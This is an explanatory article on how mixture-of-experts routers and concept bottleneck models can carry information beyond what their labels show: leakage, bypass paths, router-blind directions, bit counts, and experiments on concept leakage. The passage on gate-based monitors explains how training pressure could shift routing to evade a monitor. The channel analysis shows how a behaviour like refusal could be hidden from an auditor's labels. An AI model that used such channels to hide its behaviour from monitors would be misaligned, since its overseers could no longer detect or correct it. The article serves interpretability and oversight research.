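# Hidden information in interpretable gates and routers

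## Gates, bottlenecks and what it means for them to hide information

A gate in a neural network is a learned component whose output controls how much another component contributes, or whether it contributes. The most important gates today are in mixture-of-experts (MoE) language models. Some layers of these models contain many parallel subnetworks, called *experts*, and a gate called the *router* selects a few of them to run for each token (a word or a piece of one). Because the other experts don't run, the model can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

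The mixture-of-experts (MoE) idea dates from the early 1990s. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) made it sparse and large, with up to thousands of experts in a layer and only a handful running at a time. It is now the normal way to build a large language model. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the ten highest-ranked models with disclosed architectures on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis were all MoEs.

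For each token, the router at every MoE layer selects a short list of numbered experts. Whether these lists explain the model's output depends on where the computation that determines the output happens, and a good part of it may happen in places the lists don't cover. Knowing that a token went to the expert for dates, for example, isn't enough to conclude that the model was dealing with a date.

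### One token through a layer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a running vector for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back, so information the layer doesn't change passes to the next layer. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. An MoE layer replaces this network with a router and its experts.

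Take a token whose vector is h. The router multiplies h by a matrix W with one row per expert, which gives one score per expert. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores; this set, S, is the *expert choice*. A softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores of the chosen experts into positive numbers that add up to one, the *gate weights*. Each chosen expert processes h, the layer multiplies each output by its gate weight and sums them, and the sum goes back into the residual stream. Many recent models also have a *shared expert*, which runs for every token whatever the scores. In one line, close to the form in *SPRI* (2026), a paper on converting ordinary models into MoEs:

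$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(h) + E_{\text{shared}}(h), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}, \qquad r = Wh$$

Here is a layer with four experts and k = 2, small enough to compute by hand. The vector is h = (2, 1, 3), and all the numbers are made up.

| Expert | Its row of W | Score | Gate weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.73 | (1, 0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.27 | (0, 2, −2) |
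| 3 | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | – | does not run |
| 4 | (0.5, −1, 0) | 0 | – | does not run |

The weighted sum is 0.73 × (1, 0, 2) + 0.27 × (0, 2, −2), or about (0.73, 0.54, 0.92). If the shared expert outputs (0, 0, 1), adding that and the weighted sum to h gives (2.73, 1.54, 4.92), which the next layer receives.

If the token's first coordinate drops from 2 to 1.2, the scores become 1.2, 1, −1.2 and −0.4. Experts 1 and 2 still win, so a log of expert choices looks the same, but the gate weights change to 0.55 and 0.45. If the third coordinate of the original token flips from 3 to −3 instead, neither the choice of experts nor the gate weights change, because every router weight for that coordinate is zero. Yet all three running experts now compute on a different vector, and the residual stream carries the −3 to the layers above.

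Real routers have much bigger blind spots of this sort. Ye and colleagues split each token's vector into a part that affects the router's scores and a *router-blind* part, orthogonal to the router's weights, that doesn't affect them directly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the smaller of these two open models vectors of 2,880 numbers and 32 experts per layer, of which 4 run for each token. The router's weights have one row per expert, so they span at most 32 directions, and at least 2,848 directions have no effect on the scores, with one small exception. The gpt-oss models rescale the vector to a standard size before the router, so a large blind part shrinks all the scores together. With a purely linear router, this makes the gate weights more even but cannot reorder the experts.

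Models compute gate weights differently, and some of the differences affect what a gate can carry. gpt-oss-20b takes the softmax over the chosen experts only, as in the formula. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) takes it over all the routed experts, then keeps the top ones without rescaling. On the toy token that would give 0.66 and 0.24, which add up to 0.90, so the overall strength of the routed output also varies from token to token. The same paper argues for shared experts because many tokens need the same common knowledge, which several routed experts would otherwise each learn.

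*GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes the layer of a still larger model, K3. The layer runs 16 of 896 experts, plus two shared ones, and a sigmoid maps each expert's score to a value between 0 and 1, independently of the other scores. The router selects experts by that value plus a correction specific to each expert, but leaves the correction out of the gate weight. An expert can therefore receive a token partly because of a constant that doesn't depend on the token.

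### Hard gates, soft gates and the hope of reading them

A *hard* gate either runs a component or skips it. A *soft* gate outputs a number that scales the component's contribution. Attention weights, which set how much each token in a text contributes to another token's vector, are soft gates. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses the term "dense softmax gating" for another kind of soft gate, in which every expert gets a positive weight and the mix shifts smoothly with the input. Top-k routing first makes a hard selection of k experts, then gives them soft weights. Its output changes smoothly while the selected experts stay the same, but can jump when the selection changes.

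Gate weights and choices also differ in training. Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers a measure of error, the loss. Gate weights can be adjusted this way directly because, as Shazeer and colleagues point out, the gate values of the chosen experts have nonzero derivatives when k is above one. (With k = 1 and a softmax over the chosen expert alone, the gate weight is always 1, so its derivative is zero.) A choice has no useful derivative of its own and changes only when the underlying scores have shifted far enough.

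Designers have decent reasons to hope that a gate can also serve as an explanation. A hard choice determines which experts run, and an expert that did not run contributed nothing, so a short record of the choices at least rules some experts out. A soft weight seems to give more detail by measuring how much each part mattered.

Shazeer and colleagues listed the contexts with the highest gate weights for three of the 2,048 experts in one layer of a translation model. For expert 752, nearly all of them had the word "a" in phrases like "plays a central" and "play a leading". For expert 2004, they were mostly about speed, with words such as "rapid", "swift" and "quick". A label based on such a list would describe only the inputs for which the expert's gate weight was highest. The list does not show what the expert did with those inputs.

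Training also shapes routing for reasons unrelated to meaning. Routers tend to settle on the same few experts, so Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use, and Dai and colleagues use one too. Some of the pattern in any routing record may just come from spreading the load across experts.

Researchers are still trying to make routing auditable. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) proposes a router that takes in a lasting state vector as well as the token's vector, so that people can audit its choices. The model's layers pick 2 of 16 experts, but they also contain a shared expert that runs for every token, so even a good audit of the router would not cover that expert.

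### Leakage, bypass and faithfulness

The *concept bottleneck model* comes closest to what the designers hope for. It first predicts concepts that people have named (black wings, medium size), then predicts its answer (the species of bird) from those concepts alone. If it works as intended, the concepts are the reasons for the answer, and when a user corrects one, the answer should change to match.

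*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of how this goes wrong. A model uses a local biopsy to predict concepts such as tumour grade, then uses those concepts to recommend cancer treatment. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover. During training, the model can learn to encode signs of spread in its output for tumour grade. For example, it might output 0.91 for an aggressive tumour that has spread and 0.84 for one that has not, and a doctor would read both as "high grade". This is called *leakage*, which means that a readable component carries information about the task or the input beyond what its label describes.

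The definition has a mathematical form. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Y be the right answer, C the true value of a concept, and Ĉ the model's representation of that concept. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines task leakage as

$$I(\hat{C}; Y) > I(C; Y)$$

In the biopsy case, the model's tumour grade would predict the right treatment better than the real tumour grade does. A concept can also leak information about another concept on the list in the same way.

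*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a narrower measure, which is how much information the soft concept values add about the answer once the hard, yes-or-no values are known. In a router, this is the information in the gate weights beyond the expert choice, the difference between 0.73 and 0.55 in the toy layer. The measure misses leakage through the hard values themselves. They can leak too, though less, as *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes, and *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) observed that even a modest number of meaningless random yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the data. For example, if the "expert for dates" also gets most of the French text, its selection carries information about language that its label omits.

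A *bypass* is a path by which information reaches the output without passing through the readable component. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this arrangement as f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where the final predictor f receives both the concepts ĉ and an unrestricted representation ψ(x) of the input x. Designers often add such a path on purpose, because lists of concepts are rarely complete and accuracy can drop badly without the bypass. The same paper classifies bypasses as leakage, but for gates it is useful to separate the two because different checks detect them. A careful enough study of the gate's exact values could find leaked information, but it could not find information on a bypass, which is not in the gate. Rounding the gate weights would destroy some leakage and leave every bypass intact.

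In a strict concept bottleneck, the answer depends on the input only through the concepts. An MoE layer, by contrast, always has paths that bypass the router. In the formula above, h appears in the residual term, each chosen expert, the shared expert and Wh, and only Wh belongs to the router. The router's output determines which experts process the token and how much weight each one gets, but those experts receive the whole vector, including the blind part. Interpreting a router as a concept bottleneck therefore assumes a restriction that the architecture does not impose.

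An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what determines the model's behaviour. A routing log can be accurate without being faithful, for example if it correctly lists experts 1 and 2 but the shared expert determined the answer. Leakage does not necessarily make an explanation unfaithful. If the tumour-grade value contains some information about the spread but the final predictor does not use it, the named concepts still account for the recommendation.

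### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement that a gate "hides" information can mean three things, and they differ a lot in strength.

The weakest claim is that a channel *could* carry the information. We can settle this without training a model, by counting the states a gate can take or working out which directions the router's matrix maps to zero. For example, *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) puts a very loose ceiling of about 363 bits per token on the expert choices of gpt-oss-20b. This ceiling rules out anything higher, but it doesn't show that a trained model comes near it.

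The next claim is that a trained network actually carries the information there and uses it. These need separate evidence. To test whether the information is present, researchers train a second network to guess, say, the token from the expert choices alone. If it guesses well, the information must be there, but this is a fairly easy test to pass. The router's scores are a linear function of the token's vector, which encodes language, syntax and meaning all at once, so Ye and colleagues find it unsurprising that routing correlates with such things. Descriptions of which tokens go to which expert have the same problem. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores, so an expert that looks specialised may only reflect how the model arranges its vectors. To show that the network uses the information,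 researchers have to intervene. They can hold the expert choice fixed and alter the gate weights, force different experts to run, or switch off the shared expert, and then check whether the behaviour changes.

The strongest claim is that optimisation *pushes* information into the channel. Studying a finished model cannot establish this, because the information may be there as a by-product of something else. Testing the claim requires training experiments, ideally on networks that differ only in the suspected pressure, such as a heavier or lighter penalty for wrong concepts.

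"Hiding" does not imply intent in these claims. In the biopsy model, joint training minimises λ × (concept error) + (task error), where λ sets how much the concepts count. Outputting 0.84 instead of 0.91 for a high-grade tumour adds little to the concept error. If the difference improves the treatment recommendation enough to lower the total, gradient descent keeps it. The doctor's loss of oversight is a side effect that the objective doesn't measure. The same would apply to a router if developers added a *gate-based monitor*, a detector that classifies behaviour from expert choices or gate weights, to the training objective. Any change in the gates that reduced the monitor's penalty without raising the task error would lower the loss, whether or not the behaviour had changed.

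## Theory: how much a gated network could hide

An MoE layer could hold information that a label on the router doesn't show in three places: the expert choice, the gate weights, and the part of the token's vector that doesn't affect the router's output. How much each could hold can be calculated from the layer's design with arithmetic and some linear algebra, without experiments.

### Counting expert choices

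A router that selects k of n experts has C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) possible sets. Order doesn't matter, because the layer adds up the outputs. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and N equally likely options carry log₂ N bits. Nuriyev and Kulp use this to cap the entropy of the expert choice, H(S), which is the average information in one choice:

$$H(S) \le \log_2 \binom{n}{k}$$

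gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts, which allows 35,960 sets, or 15.1 bits per layer. Over 24 layers that comes to about 363 bits per token, the ceiling mentioned earlier. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 48 MoE layers, selects 8 of 128. That gives about 1.43 trillion sets, 40.4 bits per layer and 1,938 bits per token.

Identifying a token takes far fewer bits. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so identifying one takes log₂ 201,088, or about 17.6 bits. The routing choices in two layers of gpt-oss-20b could hold that with room to spare, and those in one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B could hold it twice over.

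Real choices carry much less information than these maximums. The per-token figure holds only if every set is equally common at every layer and no layer's choice helps to predict another's. Trained models meet neither condition, and Nuriyev and Kulp measured at most 206 bits for gpt-oss-20b.

The text can set a tighter limit. Apart from near-ties and rounding errors, the same text always produces the same choices, so the choices cannot contain more information than the text up to that point. For the first token, the limit is at most 17.6 bits, however many layers the model has. At a later token, any information beyond 17.6 bits must be about the context.

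Similar token vectors must get similar router scores, and Wang and colleagues found that some quite different vectors do too. As a result, many tokens share the same choice of experts, while other sets of experts may never be chosen.

A model does not necessarily need many combinations of experts. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) restricted a model of 0.9 billion parameters to its 500 most common expert paths early in training and kept the restriction for the rest of training. They define a path by the top-scoring expert at each layer, so 16 experts and 24 layers allow about 10²⁹ paths, or 96 bits. Telling 500 paths apart takes only 9 bits. Average accuracy was 48.9% with 500 paths and 48.7% without the restriction, but fell to 46.2% with only 10 paths.

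Load balancing has the opposite effect. Su and Liu (2026), in *Variational Inference, Entropy, and Orthogonality*, treat the router as a communication channel and show that the usual penalty for uneven use pushes the entropy of individual expert use towards its maximum. The entropy of the selected sets can still be far below its own maximum. Suppose a router splits 32 experts into eight fixed groups of four and selects each group equally often. Every expert gets the same load, but each choice carries only 3 bits, compared with 15.1 if all possible sets of four were equally likely. Su and Liu's guaranteed minimum for a balanced router that selects k of n experts, log₂ n − log₂ k, is also 3 bits here.

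The router's geometry might limit the count as well. A router with 32 independent rows can produce any list of 32 scores, so some vector exists for every set. A router that first compresses the token's vector to r numbers may not reach them all. Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, studied such routers because they are cheaper to run. They assume that the compressed vectors and the experts' own vectors have length at most 1, and that every selected expert beats every rejected one by at least a margin η. Two tokens that get different sets must then lie at least η apart after compression, and only so many points that far apart fit in a ball. The number of reachable sets is therefore at most

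$$\left(1 + \frac{2}{\eta}\right)^{r}$$

With r = 2 and η = 0.1, the bound is 441 sets, about 1% of the 35,960. With r = 4 it is 194,481, which is more than the total and so rules nothing out. Wong and colleagues also prove that, when k is fixed, r only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of experts for every set to be reachable. Narrowing the router therefore does little to limit how much information its choices can carry, unless the narrowing is severe.

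### What a label leaves out

The full entropy of the choices isn't the amount that could be hidden, because a monitor reports some of it. Suppose a monitor converts each expert choice S into a label L, such as "dates" or "other". The label depends on nothing but the choice, so the information splits exactly in two:

$$H(S) = H(L) + H(S \mid L)$$

H(S | L) is the entropy that remains in the choice S once the label L is known. This is the most information the choice could hide from someone who reads only the monitor's output.

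In a small example, a layer has four possible choices. The monitor labels A (40% of tokens) and B (10%) as "dates", and C and D (25% each) as "other". Each label covers half of the tokens, so the label carries 1 bit. Among the "dates" tokens, A and B split 80 to 20, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the choice. Among the "other" tokens, C and D split evenly, which leaves 1 bit. The average, 0.86 bits, is H(S | L).

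A real model has so many sets that even a large number of labels can leave much of the information hidden. If all 35,960 sets in a gpt-oss-20b layer were equally common, two equally common labels would convey 1 bit and leave 14.1 bits hidden. A thousand equally common labels would still leave more than 5. To leave nothing hidden, the monitor would need a separate label for every set that occurs, at every layer. Labeling whole paths this way is hopeless. Gu and colleagues point out that the 10²⁹ paths in their model far outnumber the roughly 10¹³ tokens in a typical large training run.

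Most of the remaining information may be unimportant. If two choices are both labelled "dates", which one a token gets could depend on whether the date is in English or French, or on whether it follows a comma. The hidden information about a behaviour B that the monitor is supposed to catch is I(S; B | L), which cannot exceed H(S | L) but may be zero. However, some behaviours can be encoded in very few bits. Whether a model is about to refuse a request takes only one, so reducing the upper limit from 363 bits to 30 would still leave enough room to hide it.

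### The gate weight as a second channel

Take a soft gate over two experts, both of which run. Expert 1 gets weight g and expert 2 gets 1 − g, so the layer outputs

$$g\,E_1 + (1-g)\,E_2 = E_2 + g\,(E_1 - E_2)$$

This is a point on the line between the two experts' outputs, and g determines its position. Suppose g takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 equally often. A log that records only which expert has the larger weight captures one bit. The value of g carries two bits, because it also distinguishes a larger weight of 0.8 from one of 0.6. The table shows what happens to those two bits under different treatments.

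| Weight of expert 1 | Winner | Weight rounded to the nearest half | Top-1, rescaled | Top-1, not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | expert 2 | 0 | 1 × E₂ | 0.8 × E₂ |
| 0.4 | expert 2 | 0.5 | 1 × E₂ | 0.6 × E₂ |
| 0.6 | expert 1 | 0.5 | 1 × E₁ | 0.6 × E₁ |
| 0.8 | expert 1 | 1 | 1 × E₁ | 0.8 × E₁ |
| Information: 2 bits | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Rounding to the nearest half merges the two middle values and removes half a bit of information. Rounding to 0 or 1 would leave only the winner, turning the soft gate into a hard one. The rounding has to happen inside the model, because if developers round only the logged numbers, the later layers still receive the exact mixture and the auditor knows less about it.

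With four experts, the weights can carry more information. Suppose the four gate weights of a gpt-oss-20b layer were whole percentages, none of them zero, adding up to 100. There are 156,849 ways to do this, or 17.3 bits, which is more than the 15.1 bits in the choice of experts. If the weights were in tenths, there would be 84 ways, or 6.4 bits. If they were in quarters, each expert would have to get exactly one quarter, so the weights could carry no information. A log that lists the selected experts in order of score already reveals a little of this information, because four experts have 24 possible orders (4.6 bits).

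The last two columns of the table show top-1 routing, where only the winning expert runs. Some models rescale the weights of the selected experts so that they add up to one. Su and Liu show that rescaling gives the closest possible approximation to the full softmax using only k experts, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. With k = 1, the rescaled weight is always 1, so it can't carry the second bit. Without rescaling, as in the layer Gu and colleagues describe, the winner's output is multiplied by its softmax weight of 0.6 or 0.8, so the size of the layer's output still carries the second bit.

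Designers might try to shrink the channel by making the gate nearly hard. A softmax can have a *temperature* τ, a number that divides the scores before exponentiation, so that a low temperature exaggerates the gaps between them. Rastegar (2026), in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, gives a bound for this. If the best score leads the second by Δ, all the losing experts together get at most

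$$(n-1)\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

In the example above, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 turns a winning weight of 0.8 into 0.999999 and one of 0.6 into 0.983. The gap between them shrinks from 0.2 to less than 0.02, which coarse rounding would remove. Tokens near a tie still get substantially mixed weights at any temperature above zero, and Rastegar's main result is that the share of such tokens, not the temperature alone, determines how much soft and hard routing differ. Training can also undo a low temperature by shrinking the router's weights. If τ is 0.1, shrinking them to a tenth of their size restores the original gate weights.

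### What the router cannot read

The third channel does not pass through the router's output at all. To find the router-blind part of a token's vector h, Ye and colleagues apply a *singular value decomposition* to the router's matrix W. This writes any matrix as a product of three simpler ones:

$$W = U\,\Sigma\,V^{\top}$$

From right to left, this breaks the router's computation into steps. V holds r perpendicular directions of length 1, where r is the rank of W, the number of its independent rows. Multiplying by Vᵀ measures h along each of these directions. Σ stretches each measurement by its own factor, and U mixes the results into scores. So r measurements are all that the router takes from h, and the rest of h drops out at the first step. The two parts are

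$$h_{\text{vis}} = V V^{\top} h, \qquad h_{\text{blind}} = h - V V^{\top} h$$

Because the directions in V are perpendicular and have length 1, VᵀV is the identity matrix, and therefore

$$W h_{\text{blind}} = U\Sigma\,(V^{\top}h - V^{\top}V\,V^{\top}h) = U\Sigma\,(V^{\top}h - V^{\top}h) = 0$$

In the toy layer of the first section, the blind part was the third coordinate, but it's usually a mixture of coordinates. Take a router with two experts whose rows are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and a token with h = (2, 1, 3). The scores are 5 and 1. The visible part of h is (2.5, 1, 2.5), which gives the same scores, and the blind part is (−0.5, 0, 0.5), which gives zero for both experts. A token with h = (3, 1, 2) would also score 5 and 1, because the first score is the sum of the first and third coordinates and doesn't depend on how that sum is split between them.

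Qwen3-30B-A3B has vectors of 2,048 numbers and 128 experts per layer, according to Ye and colleagues. At most 128 directions affect its router's scores, which leaves at least 1,920 (94%) that do not. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the ranking nor the softmax, so *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) subtracts the average router row before counting the directions that affect routing, which leaves at most 127. That step would be wrong for a router like K3's, because its sigmoid turns each score into a weight separately, so a common shift changes all the weights.

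These numbers count directions and don't measure information, so the 1,920 blind directions could hold most of the model's information about a token or very little of it. The distinction between visible and blind is also less sharp in practice than in the algebra, because a direction that Σ multiplies by a tiny factor counts as visible but barely changes the scores.

Adding experts doesn't necessarily shrink the blind part, either. Wong and colleagues note that the number of experts in some recent designs is no longer small compared with the width of the vector. An ordinary router would have no blind part if it had as many independent rows as the vector has numbers. But their compressed router uses only r directions, however many experts it scores. In their example, r is 16 and the vectors have 2,048 numbers, so 2,032 directions are blind.

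Each layer has its own router, so a direction that doesn't affect one router's scores may affect another's. The 24 routers in gpt-oss-20b have 32 rows each, so together they read at most 768 directions. The model's vectors have 2,880 numbers, so at least 2,112 directions have no direct effect on any router's scores. The 48 routers in Qwen3-30B-A3B have 6,144 rows in total, three times the width of its vectors, so every direction may directly affect the scores of at least one router. An auditor with the scores from every layer could in principle see more of the vector in Qwen3-30B-A3B than in gpt-oss-20b.

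### Normalisation before the router

Most of this algebra assumes that the router multiplies h directly, but the gpt-oss models rescale h first, so a large blind part can even out their gate weights. According to OpenAI's model card, they use root-mean-square normalisation, which divides the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared coordinates. This step usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which can be absorbed into W before the decomposition.

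In the two-expert example, h = (2, 1, 3) has a root mean square of 2.16, and dividing by it turns the scores of 5 and 1 into 2.31 and 0.46. A softmax then gives expert 1 a weight of 0.86. If the blind part becomes ten times larger and the visible part stays the same, the vector is (−2.5, 1, 7.5), its root mean square is 4.60, the scores are 1.09 and 0.22, and expert 1's weight drops to 0.70. The gate weights therefore reveal something about the blind part's overall size but nothing about its direction, which would hold nearly all of the detail.

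In this example the winner stays the same, but some routers, like K3's, add a constant to each expert's score before selecting. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, describes this arrangement with the constant added after normalisation. If expert 2 gets a constant of 1.5, expert 1 still wins with the original vector, by 2.31 to 1.96. With the larger blind part, expert 2 wins by 1.72 to 1.09, because normalisation shrank the scores but not the constant. So in these routers, a change entirely in the blind part can alter which expert is chosen.

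### Who reads each channel

Information that fits into a channel affects behaviour only if it also reaches a part of the network that uses it. The network's later layers receive different information from what an auditor's log records.

The blind part isn't recorded in the routing log, but it still reaches the network, because every expert that runs processes the whole vector and the residual stream passes it on to later layers. *RARE* (2026), a method for steering MoE models by adding vectors to the residual stream, depends on this. It removes from each added vector everything that the local router can read, so the scores at that layer stay exactly the same even though the experts' inputs change. The resulting changes in the experts' outputs can still shift the scores at later layers, and *RARE* needs a second correction to suppress that. Without such a correction, information that is blind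 at one layer may appear in the routing log a few layers later. Ye and colleagues' probes suggest that this transfer is common in trained models.

The 363 bits limit how much information a log of expert choices can contain, but they don't limit what the layer computes. A theory that covers only the gate can leave out this distinction. *Mixture-of-Experts under Finite-Rate Gating* (Khalesi and Deylam Salehi, 2026) models the gate as a channel with a limited rate, I(X; T), where X is the input and T the selected expert. The paper describes the gate as the only pathway by which information about the input reaches the experts, but in its own formula the selected expert also receives X directly, as it does in a transformer. If a router selected the same four experts for every token, the choice would carry zero bits, but the layer would work like an ordinary feed-forward network with four parts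 and could compute everything such a network can.

The choice of experts can reveal information to an observer that later layers cannot use. Those layers receive only a vector to which the selected experts' outputs have been added, not the experts' numbers. If experts 7 and 12 compute exactly the same function, the vector is the same whichever one runs, so later layers cannot use the difference. An observer can still see which one ran, and could perhaps work out from this whether the text was French.

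Identical experts also weaken the link between entropy and hiding. The model's accuracy is the same whichever of two identical experts runs, so training on the task favours neither, but the load-balancing penalty favours an even split. The penalty could therefore raise H(S | L) by a full bit for tokens routed to the pair without giving the network any information it can use. A decoder trained on the log might still find patterns in that bit.

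Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, supply algebra that makes this more exact, though they derived it for another purpose, working out what a model loses when developers merge two experts to save memory. Let two selected experts i and j have gate weights that add up to G, and let m be expert i's share of G. If the share changes from m to m′ while G stays the same, the layer's output moves by

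$$G\,(m' - m)\,(E_i(h) - E_j(h))$$

The effect of a shift in the gate weights depends on how far apart the two experts' outputs are, so a small shift can have a big effect, and even a large one has none if the outputs are equal. Similarly, if expert j replaces expert i at weight g, the output changes by g times the difference between the experts' outputs. However, in models that don't rescale the weights, their total, G, can vary from token to token, and later layers can read it even when the experts are identical.

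The choice between two nearly identical experts can still carry information that later layers use. Suppose two experts agree except that one adds 0.01 to a single coordinate, and the selected expert has a gate weight of 0.73. The choice then shifts that coordinate by 0.0073. If nothing else uses the coordinate, a later layer can multiply it by a hundred or more and recover which expert ran. If other information makes the coordinate vary by about 1 from token to token, the signal is probably lost. The size of the difference between the experts therefore doesn't determine on its own whether the network can use the choice.

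The gap also depends on the token. Two experts can behave alike on almost all text but differ sharply on a rare kind of input, and averaging the comparison over ordinary text would make them look like duplicates.

In some designs, routing information can also pass directly between routers. Gu and colleagues compare their model with one in which each router also receives a running state from the routers below it. That state might carry information about an earlier routing decision to a later router without any expert's output carrying it, so even a choice between identical experts could be useful to the network.

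## Controlled experiments on concept bottlenecks

The calculations so far only give an upper limit on how much information a gate could carry. Concept bottleneck models offer the cleanest test of whether a trained network puts extra information into a readable soft layer. Researchers choose the concept labels, and in a strict bottleneck the input can affect the answer only through the concept values. If the model answers better than the true concept labels would allow, the extra information must have come through those values.

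### The parity task

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues built an extreme case from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in which a model had to tell odd digits from even ones. They trained the concept network on only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so the true labels could not help with parity.

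The two networks were trained sequentially. The concept network was trained first, without the parity labels, and then a second network learned to predict parity from the two concept probabilities. According to the paper, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) had already found leakage in models trained jointly on concepts and task, and had suggested that training the concepts without the task would reduce it. The second network still classified 69% of the test images correctly.

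Mahinpei and colleagues expected 50% from the true labels but did not measure it. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) compared soft probabilities with the same probabilities rounded to yes or no. Over ten runs, the soft probabilities averaged 67.3% and the rounded ones 50.5%. The worst soft run (65.2%) was far above the best rounded one (51.6%). The effect evidently doesn't depend on small details of the setup, since their version differs a little from the earlier one. It names the missing digits as 3 and 4, and it predicts parity by looking up the three training images with the most similar concept values.

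Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001 for "is a 4" both mean no, but they differ because one image looks more like a 4 than the other. In the original experiment, the "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the images vary most. An image's position along that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy, and the concept values gave the second network an approximate measure of that position.

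### Why concepts leak without the task

Lockhart and colleagues reproduced the effect with four clusters of points on a plane. A simple concept network draws a line between the points that have the concept and those that don't, then turns each point's distance from the line into a probability. Suppose it draws a horizontal line through zero, so that only a point's height matters. With a weight of 1, the cluster centres get these values:

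| Cluster centre | True concept | Class to predict | Soft concept value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

The true concept does not help predict the class, because each concept value covers one cluster of each class. The soft value separates all four clusters. In the experiment, soft values predicted the class with 85.6% accuracy and hard values with 49.5%. The concept network was trained without any information about the class. Its soft values still helped predict the class because a probability computed from a distance preserves that distance, and the class depended on it.

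Mahinpei and colleagues also tried meaningless concepts. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values, labelled each image by the side it fell on, and used these labels to predict parity for images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard labels | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
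| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network given the raw pixels got 99%, so a hundred meaningless soft concepts came fairly close to conveying the whole image.

Although random, these concepts were not entirely arbitrary. The coefficients of every plane lay between 0 and 1, so each concept roughly indicates whether the image contains more than a certain amount of ink. A 0 or a 6 usually takes more ink than a 1 or a 7, which probably explains much of the hard labels' success, and perhaps why it levels off at 78%. Ink explains the soft values less well, because a hundred hard thresholds should already measure it quite finely, and the soft values still added 14 percentage points.

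The amount of leakage also depends on how the network produces its concept values. In another artificial task from the same paper, the true concepts predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. With the same concepts and data, accuracy was 95.9% using unbounded concept scores and 89.5% using scores passed through a sigmoid, which squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1.

### What joint training adds

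Unlike joint training, sequential training does not reward the concept network for encoding the task, so the parity result is evidence that information can be present and usable even when training does not reward encoding it.

Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent random numbers, x, y and z, for each example and gave the network seven features computed from them. The concepts were whether each number was positive, and the task was to decide whether at least two of the three were. They gave one model concept labels for x and y only. The signs of x and y determine the answer when they agree, which happens half the time; otherwise the answer depends on the sign of z. A model that knows only the signs of x and y can therefore reach at most 75% accuracy (the paper gives the limit as about 83%, but its network trained on the true signs also got 75%).

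The jointly trained model reached more than 90% accuracy whenever λ, the weight on concept errors, was 0.1 or lower. With large values of λ, its accuracy fell well below that of an ordinary network. Only λ changed between these runs, so this is direct evidence that the task loss caused the model to encode information about z in the values labelled x and y. The experiment used only one small artificial dataset, but its design is the right one for testing this effect.

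The experiment then measured how well each concept value predicts the sign of z, using the AUC. This is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher value than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Concepts in the model | Value labelled x | Value labelled y | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y and z | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.9995 (labelled z) |
| x and y | 0.75 | 0.74 | none |
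| x, y and one unlabelled value | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

Even with all three concepts labelled, the values for x and y contained some information about z. Leaving z off the list increased this leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues correctly conclude that the extra unlabelled value did not solve the problem, because it did not match z consistently and the labelled values still leaked. But it did remove more than half of the increase. The spread of 0.4 is also hard to interpret. An unlabelled value has no fixed direction, so an AUC near 0 is just as informative as one near 1. The wide spread may therefore mean that the value tracked z well in many runs, but sometimes in the opposite direction.

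### Measuring leakage

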